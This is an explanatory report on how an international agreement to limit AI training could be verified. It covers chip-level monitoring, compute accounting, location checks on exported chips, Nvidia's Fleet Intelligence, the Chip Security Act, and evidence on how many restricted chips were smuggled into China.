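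The security record of such features is poor. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of Confidential Computing and related protections. Chip companies have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security, and they usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Replacing four million H100s instead, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion.

### Why rivals can't rely on each other's chips

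A company that rents computers usually trusts the chip's designer, its manufacturer or the data centre's operator. In an agreement between rival states, one government might control or influence all three. Suppose a Huawei chip in a Chinese data centre produces a signed report that it has done no forbidden training. American inspectors would be trusting a Chinese design in a building that Chinese staff control. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem with an Nvidia chip in Texas.

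American inspectors might trust reports from an Nvidia chip in China, but Chinese officials could fear that the chip was leaking secrets or that Washington could disable it.

Examining chips in a data centre may not show whether they have been tampered with. Ansari notes that a state with a specialist laboratory could alter individual chips, but that altering thousands one at a time would be uneconomic. He is more worried about a weakness added during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would contain it and comparing them with one another would not reveal it.

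Inspectors would instead need the original design. They could take apart a random sample of chips layer by layer, scan the circuits and compare them with the design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the problems that still need research, and it would require chip companies to disclose valuable designs. Ansari recommends aiming for hardware that shows when it has been tampered with, since hardware that no state could tamper with is probably unachievable.

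### Devices that both sides can inspect

If separate devices monitored the AI chips, neither country would have to trust the other's chips to report their own activity. These devices could be much simpler than an AI chip, and both countries could use the same published design. Each could watch the factory, take apart a random sample of the devices and put the rest in cases that reveal tampering. The operator would limit what data the devices sent out, and the verifier would inspect them for tampering.

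The evidence would be less direct, however, because what happened inside the chip would have to be inferred from outside it. This kind of monitoring would also take a huge number of devices. The most precise version might need one per chip, and analysts expected Nvidia to ship between 1.5 and 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. Putting one device in each server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

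#### Network taps

A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between computers. The verifier compares the sample with the traffic that the declared job should have produced. A tap can't read encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key. Capturing all traffic between AI chips would require manufacturers to redesign some of their most advanced networking equipment. Taps placed further from the chips are easier to install but miss much of the traffic.

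*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world so that both sides could check it later. The gateway is still a schematic design.

#### Guarantee processors

Petrie and colleagues would put the monitor much closer to the chip. Their "guarantee processor", the device in Aarne and Petrie's proposal, shares a sealed enclosure with the AI chip and handles everything going in or out. It works in several steps:

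1. The processor observes the chip's instructions and data and keeps a record of its work.
2. It exchanges signed records with the processors on other chips in the same job.
3. Together, they add up the work and issue a short statement, such as that a model took less than a set number of FLOP to train.
4. The verifier checks the signature without seeing the model, the data or the exact total.

If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the key it uses for signing. Its owners could also set it to destroy the AI chip. The processor could require a software update every three months or so, and block the chip if the update didn't arrive. That would keep security up to date, but it would also give whoever approves the updates a lot of power.

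Petrie and his colleagues want the whole design to be open to inspection and all parties to monitor the supply chain. They are confident that some version can work but expect early ones to be less secure and support only simpler rules. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the extra processor would slow down the AI chip.

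#### Physical sensors

Sensors could measure a chip's power use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions, which often follow different patterns when training AI models than when running them for users. In data from a computing centre that cooperated, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Ansari warns that nobody has systematically tested whether this accuracy holds when operators try to disguise their work, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms for methods that use power alone.

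A more recent paper, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. The recordings cover training, serving and work unrelated to AI, and some contain bursts of training hidden within declared serving. Including disguised work brings the test closer to what a treaty would need, but measurements on one chip can't show how well the method would work across thousands of chips running different jobs.

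#### Limits on connections

The verifier could also make forbidden training impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre's chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry the text a model produces for users, but would be too slow for the updates that chips normally exchange during a large training run. Inspectors would have to monitor the cables but wouldn't need to see any code. Training methods that need less communication could make this approach less effective.

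### Re-running samples of a training run

Yonadav Shavit proposed the best-known method for checking a declared training run in 2023. He built on earlier work by Jia and colleagues, who had noticed that training leaves a trail that is hard to recreate without doing the work. In outline, Ansari describes the procedure like this:

1. During training, the chips save occasional snapshots of the model and record which data they have used.
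2. The operator gives the verifier a short code calculated from each snapshot. Changing the snapshot later would change the code, so the operator can't quietly replace it.
3. After the run, the verifier picks segments at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust starts from the snapshot at the beginning of a segment, repeats the declared training, and compares the result with the next snapshot.

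The sampling formula for chip registers applies here too. If 5% of a run's segments are false and re-running a false segment always exposes it, re-running 60 random segments has about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. In a run of 10,000 segments, that would repeat 0.6% of the work.

The assumption that a false segment always fails is the weak point. Honest results match only approximately because computers differ slightly, and researchers have found that an operator may be able to produce convincing snapshots without doing all the declared work. Shavit left a provably secure and efficient version to future research.

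Choosing chips for the trusted computer is also difficult. Baker and colleagues would have the verifier supply and guard the chips while the operator controls what information leaves the building. The verifier would rather not use the operator's brand of chip, which might contain a hidden weakness, but its own chips may give slightly different results from the operator's. One expert they interviewed estimated that simulating the operator's chip on trusted hardware could cost about 10,000 times as much as running the chip itself.

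### Adding up the chip-hours

Re-running samples can confirm the jobs an operator declares, but an operator could leave a job off the list. Compute accounting is meant to catch this. In the simplest version, electricity meters show how many hours the chips were active. The verifier then calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

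Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves on a given job. Any chip hours unaccounted for might have gone to forbidden work.

Running 10,000 H100s for 30 days provides 7.2 million chip-hours, enough for about 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation. If the operator declares that much work and the verifier assumes 40%, the declared work accounts for all the chip-hours. But if the operator's engineers secretly reached 50%, the declared work would have taken only about 5.8 million. The other 1.4 million would be enough for about 2.6×10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared training.

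The verifier could instead assume 50% utilisation, but an honest operator that managed only 40% would then appear to have 1.4 million unexplained hours. Baker and colleagues say utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90% depending on the job, although about 50% is common in training. They suggest helping honest operators reach the utilisation the verifier assumes. Between the United States and China, this would mean one country giving technical help to its rival.

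Another version of compute accounting estimates the number of operations from the chips' power use. But the energy per operation varies with the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving through memory and the temperature. Training software also repeats some calculations to avoid storing the results, so a chip may do more operations than the declared model seems to need. The verifier could instead compare the detailed pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared job. Nobody yet knows how easily an operator could imitate that pattern.

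If researchers reduced the combined error from all these sources to 5%, about 5×10²³ FLOP would remain unexplained in a month for 10,000 H100s, and 6×10²⁴ in a year. The monthly figure is half the limit at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run, while the yearly figure is six times that limit and about twice the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3.

If the error varied randomly from month to month, a year of measurements would reduce it to about 1.4%, or 1.8×10²⁴ FLOP. A constant error wouldn't average out, and an operator that discovered it could exploit it every month. To keep the unexplained total below 10²⁴ FLOP a year, the verifier would need a combined error below 0.8%.

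A looser limit is much easier to check. Under a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, a 5% error on 10,000 H100s would take about 160 years to add up to a violation. But the unexplained amount grows with the number of chips, and 5% of a million H100s is equivalent to a cluster of 50,000. Baker and colleagues think external monitoring best suits the early stages of an agreement, when a small undeclared share of computing would matter less.

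### Evidence from people

Three of the six layers need little new technology. The published contributor lists have 287 names for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Many others build and maintain data centres or supply their equipment. Any of them might notice a large violation, or know something that contradicts their employer's declaration.

Baker and colleagues suggest that employees regularly visit an office run by the verifier. If many people go, the employer can't tell who reported something. Staff could also see relevant parts of the employer's declaration in confidence and say whether they were true. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, recommends financial rewards and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. His model is the American securities regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects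 and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

An engineer who reports a secret state project to a foreign government would probably take a far greater risk than an employee who reports financial fraud at home. Interviews work only if the people being questioned cannot lie convincingly. National intelligence agencies can work without the other government's consent, but they may be unable to share their evidence without exposing their sources.

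These layers may also weaken as AI does more of the work engineers do now. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. But inspectors could monitor AI systems closely with fewer legal and moral objections.

### How ready the technology is

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026. He based the ratings on published research and used the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. The table gives examples from each category. Some mechanisms appear in more than one category because a simple version may be ready long before a version that could withstand a hostile state.

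| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Site inspections, cloud companies' records, basic power monitoring |
| Near term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, software-based location checks, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Counting operations on the chip, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches |
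| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training that starts only when several governments approve, bandwidth limits built into chips |

Most of the mechanisms that are ready help a government regulate companies in its own territory. Site inspections are the main exception. Counting operations on the chip and proving how a model was trained, two of the mechanisms a treaty would most need, are immature.

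Ansari cites a 2024 estimate of how long on-chip mechanisms would take, by Aarne, Fist and Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They expected that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the mechanisms, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the new chips to enter use. A programme starting at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Devices added to existing chips might arrive sooner, but they would still need testing and mass production.

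Little money has gone into this work. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for guarantee processors and related devices in 2024, and an expected $2–10 million for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025. More funding might speed up development, but replacing chips already in use would still take years.

Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who could stay in a data centre, watch the equipment and examine the code would need fewer sophisticated devices. As a fallback, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require switching off any chips that inspectors can't account for. This is easy to verify, but governments would have to accept either the loss of valuable computing power or the intrusive inspections needed to avoid it.

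### A limit that keeps falling

Even a good verification system would have more to check each year. If algorithms keep improving at their historical rate of about threefold a year, two years from now about 1,100 H100s could do the work that takes 10,000 today, and four years from now about 120 could do it. Work that now needs a cluster large enough for satellites to find could then be done by one that fits in a shipping container or two. More efficient chips would reduce the cluster's size and power use further.

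Distributed training is also advancing. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on computers on different continents connected at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari says it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models. If they can, ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could together do the work of a 10,000-chip data centre, and none would need the cooling towers that make a large site easy to find. Keeping the links between groups of chips slow would also become a weaker safeguard.

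Some improvements don't require a large training run. A developer can adapt an existing model, often using less than 1% of the compute used in its original training, or let a finished model spend longer on each answer. A limit on training compute may not cover either.

The internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller concludes that AI compute is ordinary distributed computing, and that controlling it would mean controlling nearly all computing. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical argument against compute governance, and thinks large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps improving. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about chips that inspectors already know about, because a lower limit doesn't make those chips harder to monitor, though it does raise the cost. Their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips.

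Baker and colleagues accept that rules on compute probably can't keep a given AI ability out of reach forever. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced systems while governments prepare defences against what those systems can do. If governments needed more time, they could restrict chip production or research into better algorithms.

Research would be especially hard to police. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many promising ideas fail when researchers try them on larger models, so developers would still need bigger and more visible experiments to find the ones that work. But the early experiments would fit on half as many chips as the draft treaty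 lets people keep outside declared facilities.

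## Location checks on exported chips

Checking where a chip is located is much easier than checking what it does, and companies have begun checking location. In late 2026, Nvidia and the US Congress were moving to extend location checks on AI chips sold abroad. These checks are the closest thing in practice to a hardware rule, but only the United States sets them, and their main purpose is to keep chips out of China.

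### Measuring distance by reply time

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, favours a method that measures how quickly a chip answers a message. Brass and Aarne describe it in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. In outline, it works like this:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number.
2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back.
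3. The server checks the signature to confirm which chip replied, and records how long the reply took.
4. Because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond (ms), so if a signal takes 10 ms to go from a server to a chip and back, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. A reply to a server in Singapore within 10 ms could rule out China's Hainan island, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A server in Taipei would need a reply within about 1 ms to rule out mainland China, because the Chinese coast is less than 200 km away.

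Busy networks, indirect routes and slow signing make a chip seem further away than it is. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one is only a reason to investigate. A chip in Singapore with a poor connection could look like one that smugglers had moved to Shanghai.

Brass and Aarne put the method's precision at 10 km to 1,000 km. GPS can be accurate to about 3 metres, but it may not work inside a data centre, and anyone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment.

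One paper estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) attributes a higher figure to the same paper: under $1 million for the chips' built-in software, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The annual cost matches an estimate in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 400 H100s. A demonstration on H100s used Google's existing cloud servers, and doing so could reduce the cost further.

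### Ways to defeat the check

A verifier can get a tighter estimate by assuming that messages travel at the usual speed of internet traffic, which is slower than light in fibre. But an owner with a private fibre line can send replies faster than that, making a chip seem closer than it is. If the verifier assumes an effective speed of 100 km per millisecond, a 9 ms round trip would place the chip within 450 km, although a chip 900 km away could reply that fast over a direct line. Assuming the speed of light in a vacuum would close this loophole but increase the maximum distance to 1,350 km.

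Someone who took control of a landmark server could falsify the times it recorded. An owner could also extract a chip's key and use it to fake the chip's location. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* therefore proposes identifying chips by characteristics of their hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

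IAPS expects location checks to deter most smugglers, especially if regulators also keep a central register of chips. It is less confident that the checks would work against technically advanced opponents, and in an agreement between the United States and China, the parties that might cheat would be states.

The method also can't locate a chip that is switched off, such as one in a warehouse or on a ship. It doesn't show who is using a chip or for what, so a Malaysian data centre could pass every check while renting its chips to a Chinese company.

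### Other checks that could start soon

Avellar and Grunewald would combine delay-based checks with other methods that could start within about a year. The table gives their ratings of five ways to check a chip's location. The ratings apply to enforcing American export controls, under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks on foreign buyers.

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
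|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers and shell companies |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive | Cost, and dummy equipment |
| Remote video | Medium | Fairly invasive | Staged or AI-generated footage |
| Random return requests | High | Fairly invasive | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Reply times | High | Not invasive | No information until the chip is installed |

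A random return request gives an owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver a particular chip to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If the chip had gone to another country, it would probably arrive late. Avellar and Grunewald don't expect these requests to disrupt data centres much, because operators already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

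This check would be harder to use between rivals. A Chinese company would have to leave a Huawei chip in an American embassy, where specialists could study or tamper with it before returning it. An American company would have the same worry about leaving an Nvidia chip in a Chinese embassy.

Smugglers can also deceive inspectors on site. Prosecutors allege that smugglers fooled American inspectors with non-working servers carrying copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors check whether the equipment works, and suggest that a chip, once switched on, could use its key to confirm its identity.

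The US Bureau of Industry and Security has too few resources to inspect every buyer, so it would give much of the work to exporters and private auditors. But in an agreement between rivals, neither government could leave the checking to the other's chip companies.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its chips are. It announced the tool in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the program sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. It can read information from the chips but can't change how they work.

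Location is a small part of what Nvidia's monitoring software collects. It also records power use, temperature, memory traffic, how busy each chip is and how well connected chips communicate (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). A verifier could use some of these measurements for compute accounting, which also makes them more sensitive than a chip's location.

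The software can estimate a chip's location from chip data and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, it also uses attestation to confirm that the chips are genuine. It works on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but without attestation.

Nvidia reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's count. This figure does not show whether the tool has caught or prevented any diversion.

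The tool was voluntary at first, so a smuggler could decline to install it. Nvidia later reportedly required it for cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a wider requirement for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

Nvidia says customers can use Fleet Intelligence to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", in a statement quoted in Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs*. The company also promises to continue checking chips at customers' sites after delivery.

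Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how the audits would confirm a chip's location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out that Nvidia also didn't announce any penalties for refusing. The requirement doesn't cover American cloud companies, and Nvidia didn't mention foreign companies that buy chips for their own use.

Some customers will accept tracking if it helps them buy chips. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American Nvidia partner with a hub in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval. But he worried that the new American export rules would slow sales to honest customers.

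### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require checks on exported chips. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main provisions of the committee's version. It lets the Commerce Department choose the type of check, which could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify, as would messages that test a chip's location. The bill therefore doesn't guarantee that chips will have any new technical feature. It sets these deadlines:

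| Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Commerce requires exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying whether they have gone to a barred destination | One year after the bill becomes law |
| Commerce issues a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering to BIS | One year after the bill becomes law |
| Commerce completes an assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years after the bill becomes law |
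| Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms | Up to two years after completing the assessment |

If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic checks would be due by December 2027. Stronger ones might not arrive until December 2030, and Commerce could decide not to require them at all. The bill's original version allowed 180 days for the basic checks and the reporting rule, and one year for the assessment. Commerce would then have had to require any stronger mechanisms it found appropriate.

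The reporting rule would apply whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a barred destination. It would not require proof that the chip had moved, but it would allow time to repair a faulty mechanism. This is a sensible way to catch smuggling, but it could cause trouble between rivals. If ordinary faults made 1% of a million chips fail a check each month, either government could treat the 10,000 unexplained cases as evidence of cheating.

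Rehman's main criticism is that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. An owner who knew the date could bring diverted chips back for the day. The bill would also let Commerce record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants this register to be mandatory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked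 it to confirm his account.

Foster is a sponsor of the bill, but Fleet Intelligence supports his claim that Nvidia can locate chips when their owners cooperate. The industry's doubts are more convincing about owners who try to deceive the system. Fleet Intelligence relies on software that customers install themselves, so its use so far provides little evidence of how well it would resist deception.

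On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the bill in the annual defence authorisation act. The people who told Eastland of Bloomberg about the decision said that the bill had changed little and that they expected the final text within days. Congress had not yet voted on the act, but it has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century.

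The same package includes a bill that would block, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Congress is therefore not offering China better access to chips in return for accepting location checks.

### China's objection to the H20

Beijing objected to the idea of tracking American chips well before Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American export controls. The Trump administration had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier.

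Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's notice. The regulator's main grounds were that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Citing Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the regulator ordered Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" and submit documents. The notice mentions serious security problems but does not describe a specific flaw in the H20.

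Nvidia denied the accusation, saying its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). The following week it also rejected calls in the United States for remote off-switches, arguing that hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*).

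The regulator's complaint combined three different things. A backdoor gives someone secret access to a chip, a location check reveals roughly where it is, and an off-switch stops it from working. Fleet Intelligence is consistent with Nvidia's denial because customers install it openly and it can't disable chips.

Some American proposals connect tracking chips with disabling them. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators could use "region locking" to slow or shut down a chip whose location they can't verify. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and the system would check the licence before the chip could connect. Chinese officials could therefore reasonably worry that a location check would later become a way to disable chips.

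Chinese authorities also had other reasons to discourage the use of American chips. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned about backdoors in foreign chips and recommended domestic ones for sensitive posts. American officials had also publicly called the H20 outdated and said that selling it could limit Huawei's growth, which made the Chinese more sceptical of the chip. The security complaint may have been sincere, but it also helped the government steer companies towards Chinese chips.

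Nobody was offering Beijing a matching check on American data centres, so the dispute is weak evidence of how it would respond to one.

### Turning a seller's check into a shared rule

American export officials mainly want to know whether a chip is outside China. An agreement would require proof that chips were at declared sites inside both countries, which is a harder technical problem. Brass and Aarne think the technology is ready for the anti-smuggling check, but that several problems remain unsolved in securely locating a chip anywhere in the world.

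Timing a chip's replies to a server in Seoul could not show which Chinese data centre the chip was in. The United States and China would each need servers they trusted near the other's declared sites. Even then, a reply within 1 ms would only place a chip within 150 km of the server, so inspectors would still have to visit to confirm which building it was in.

The rule would also have to cover many more chips. Nvidia's requirement doesn't apply to Huawei's chips, and the Chip Security Act doesn't cover chips that American companies use in the United States. If the United States wanted to check chips in Guizhou, China would probably expect to do the same in Virginia.

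The table compares the American system, as Avellar and Grunewald and the reports on Fleet Intelligence describe it, with what rivals would need.

| | American system | Shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Secret keys | The chipmaker gives each chip its key | Both governments can confirm that nobody has kept a copy |
| Landmark servers | The chipmaker runs them | Each government has servers it trusts |
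| Data | Nvidia's cloud service receives it, and BIS can audit customers | Both governments receive only what the rule requires |
| Disabling chips | Fleet Intelligence can't do it, but future American rules might require it | Neither government can do it or add the ability later |
| Failed checks | BIS investigates | Both governments follow an agreed procedure |

#### Who holds the keys

If Huawei kept copies of its chips' keys, one machine at a declared site could answer location checks for thousands of chips hidden elsewhere. Nvidia could do the same for the United States. To prevent this, the two governments could watch each other's factories as the chips received their keys, or keep the keys in the jointly inspected devices described earlier. Hardware fingerprints might make stolen keys less useful, but they would have to work on millions of chips made by different companies.

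#### Who sees the data

Reports differ on how much Nvidia currently knows about where its chips are. Jacobs writes that the company can see when chips appear where they shouldn't be, while Tom's Hardware reports that it doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Chinese AI companies would be unlikely to send Nvidia records of how busy their chips were, as would American companies with Huawei.

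A location rule doesn't need this information. A data centre could report only each chip's identity, the time of the check and whether it passed. Each government would still learn where the other's chips were, which could reveal targets, as discussed earlier.

Other countries may want the data too. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. If American or Chinese companies kept chips in Malaysia, an agreement would have to settle which data the Malaysian government could see.

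#### Who can disable a chip

An inspector could confirm from Fleet Intelligence's open-source code that it contains no off-switch, but the chip itself could still have one, because Nvidia also controls the built-in software underneath and could change it with an update. Each side would have to be able to examine updates before installing them. The United States would also have to exempt chips covered by the agreement from any law like the one Foster is planning.

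#### Why either side would accept

Nvidia can impose checks because its customers want its chips, but it has much less leverage in China. It earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October 2026, but has told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling the H200 there. American conditions of sale don't apply to Huawei's chips. Beijing would have to order Huawei to adopt the checks, and would have little reason to unless the United States accepted the same checks on its own chips.

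## What chip export controls since 2022 have shown

Since October 2022, American officials have been trying to count China's AI chips and limit their number without Beijing's consent. An agreement would also require counting and limiting chips, so four years of export controls give some idea of how hard that is. But an agreement would oblige the Chinese government to help, which the export controls did not. It is also impossible to observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls.

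### How the limits work

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the first rules on 7 October 2022. It wanted to limit China's advanced weapons, military planning and human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022). Exporters would need a licence to send China any chip above a certain performance level, and BIS would usually refuse to grant one.

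BIS measures performance in a unit it now calls total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds comparable, because a chip can do more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts.

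The 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more, so Nvidia had to reduce only one of these figures. It designed the H800 for China, with the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links to other chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later by dropping the test of link speed. It also added a test of performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) to stop buyers getting round the limit by combining many small, efficient chips. The rule covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly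 missed both tests.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | American policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted since October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 3,350 | Allowed until the 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Allowed until April 2025, and again from July 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 900 | 4,800 | Licences considered case by case since January 2026 |

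The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed, but its memory is faster. Running a finished model often depends more on memory than on arithmetic, so the H20 was still useful for that work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports before the 2025 restriction at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents. At 15% each, that is roughly 1.5 million chips. An inventory in H100-equivalents would therefore understate how many users those chips could serve.

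Nvidia legally designed chips to fit under the limits, and each redesign brought it about a year of sales before the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded. When the 2023 changes appeared, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023) noted that the press expected further updates at least once a year. BIS could make those updates alone, but if the United States and China shared a limit, they would have to agree on every correction, and Nvidia and Huawei would both have reason to design around it.

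### How many restricted chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for false or exaggerated claims, then scaled it up for undetected diversion, which gave an estimate of about 530,000. Its central assumption was that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

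Epoch AI estimated smuggling from the Chinese end by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each sold. It assumed that 38 to 150 dealers operated in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and it also allowed for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This method gave about 700,000 chips. The final estimate is a weighted combination of the two results.

Estimates of total diversion depend heavily on the share assumed to be detected. Taken at face value, 282,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% of diversion was detected, but 2.8 million if only 10% was. Almost 90% of the 282,000 also comes from two cases, described below, that no court had confirmed when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

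Other estimates are similar, but they share some of the same data and methods. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they called the data patchy and probably unreliable. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI used the CNAS method of counting dealers.

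Trade records are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could account for most of the difference, although countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons.

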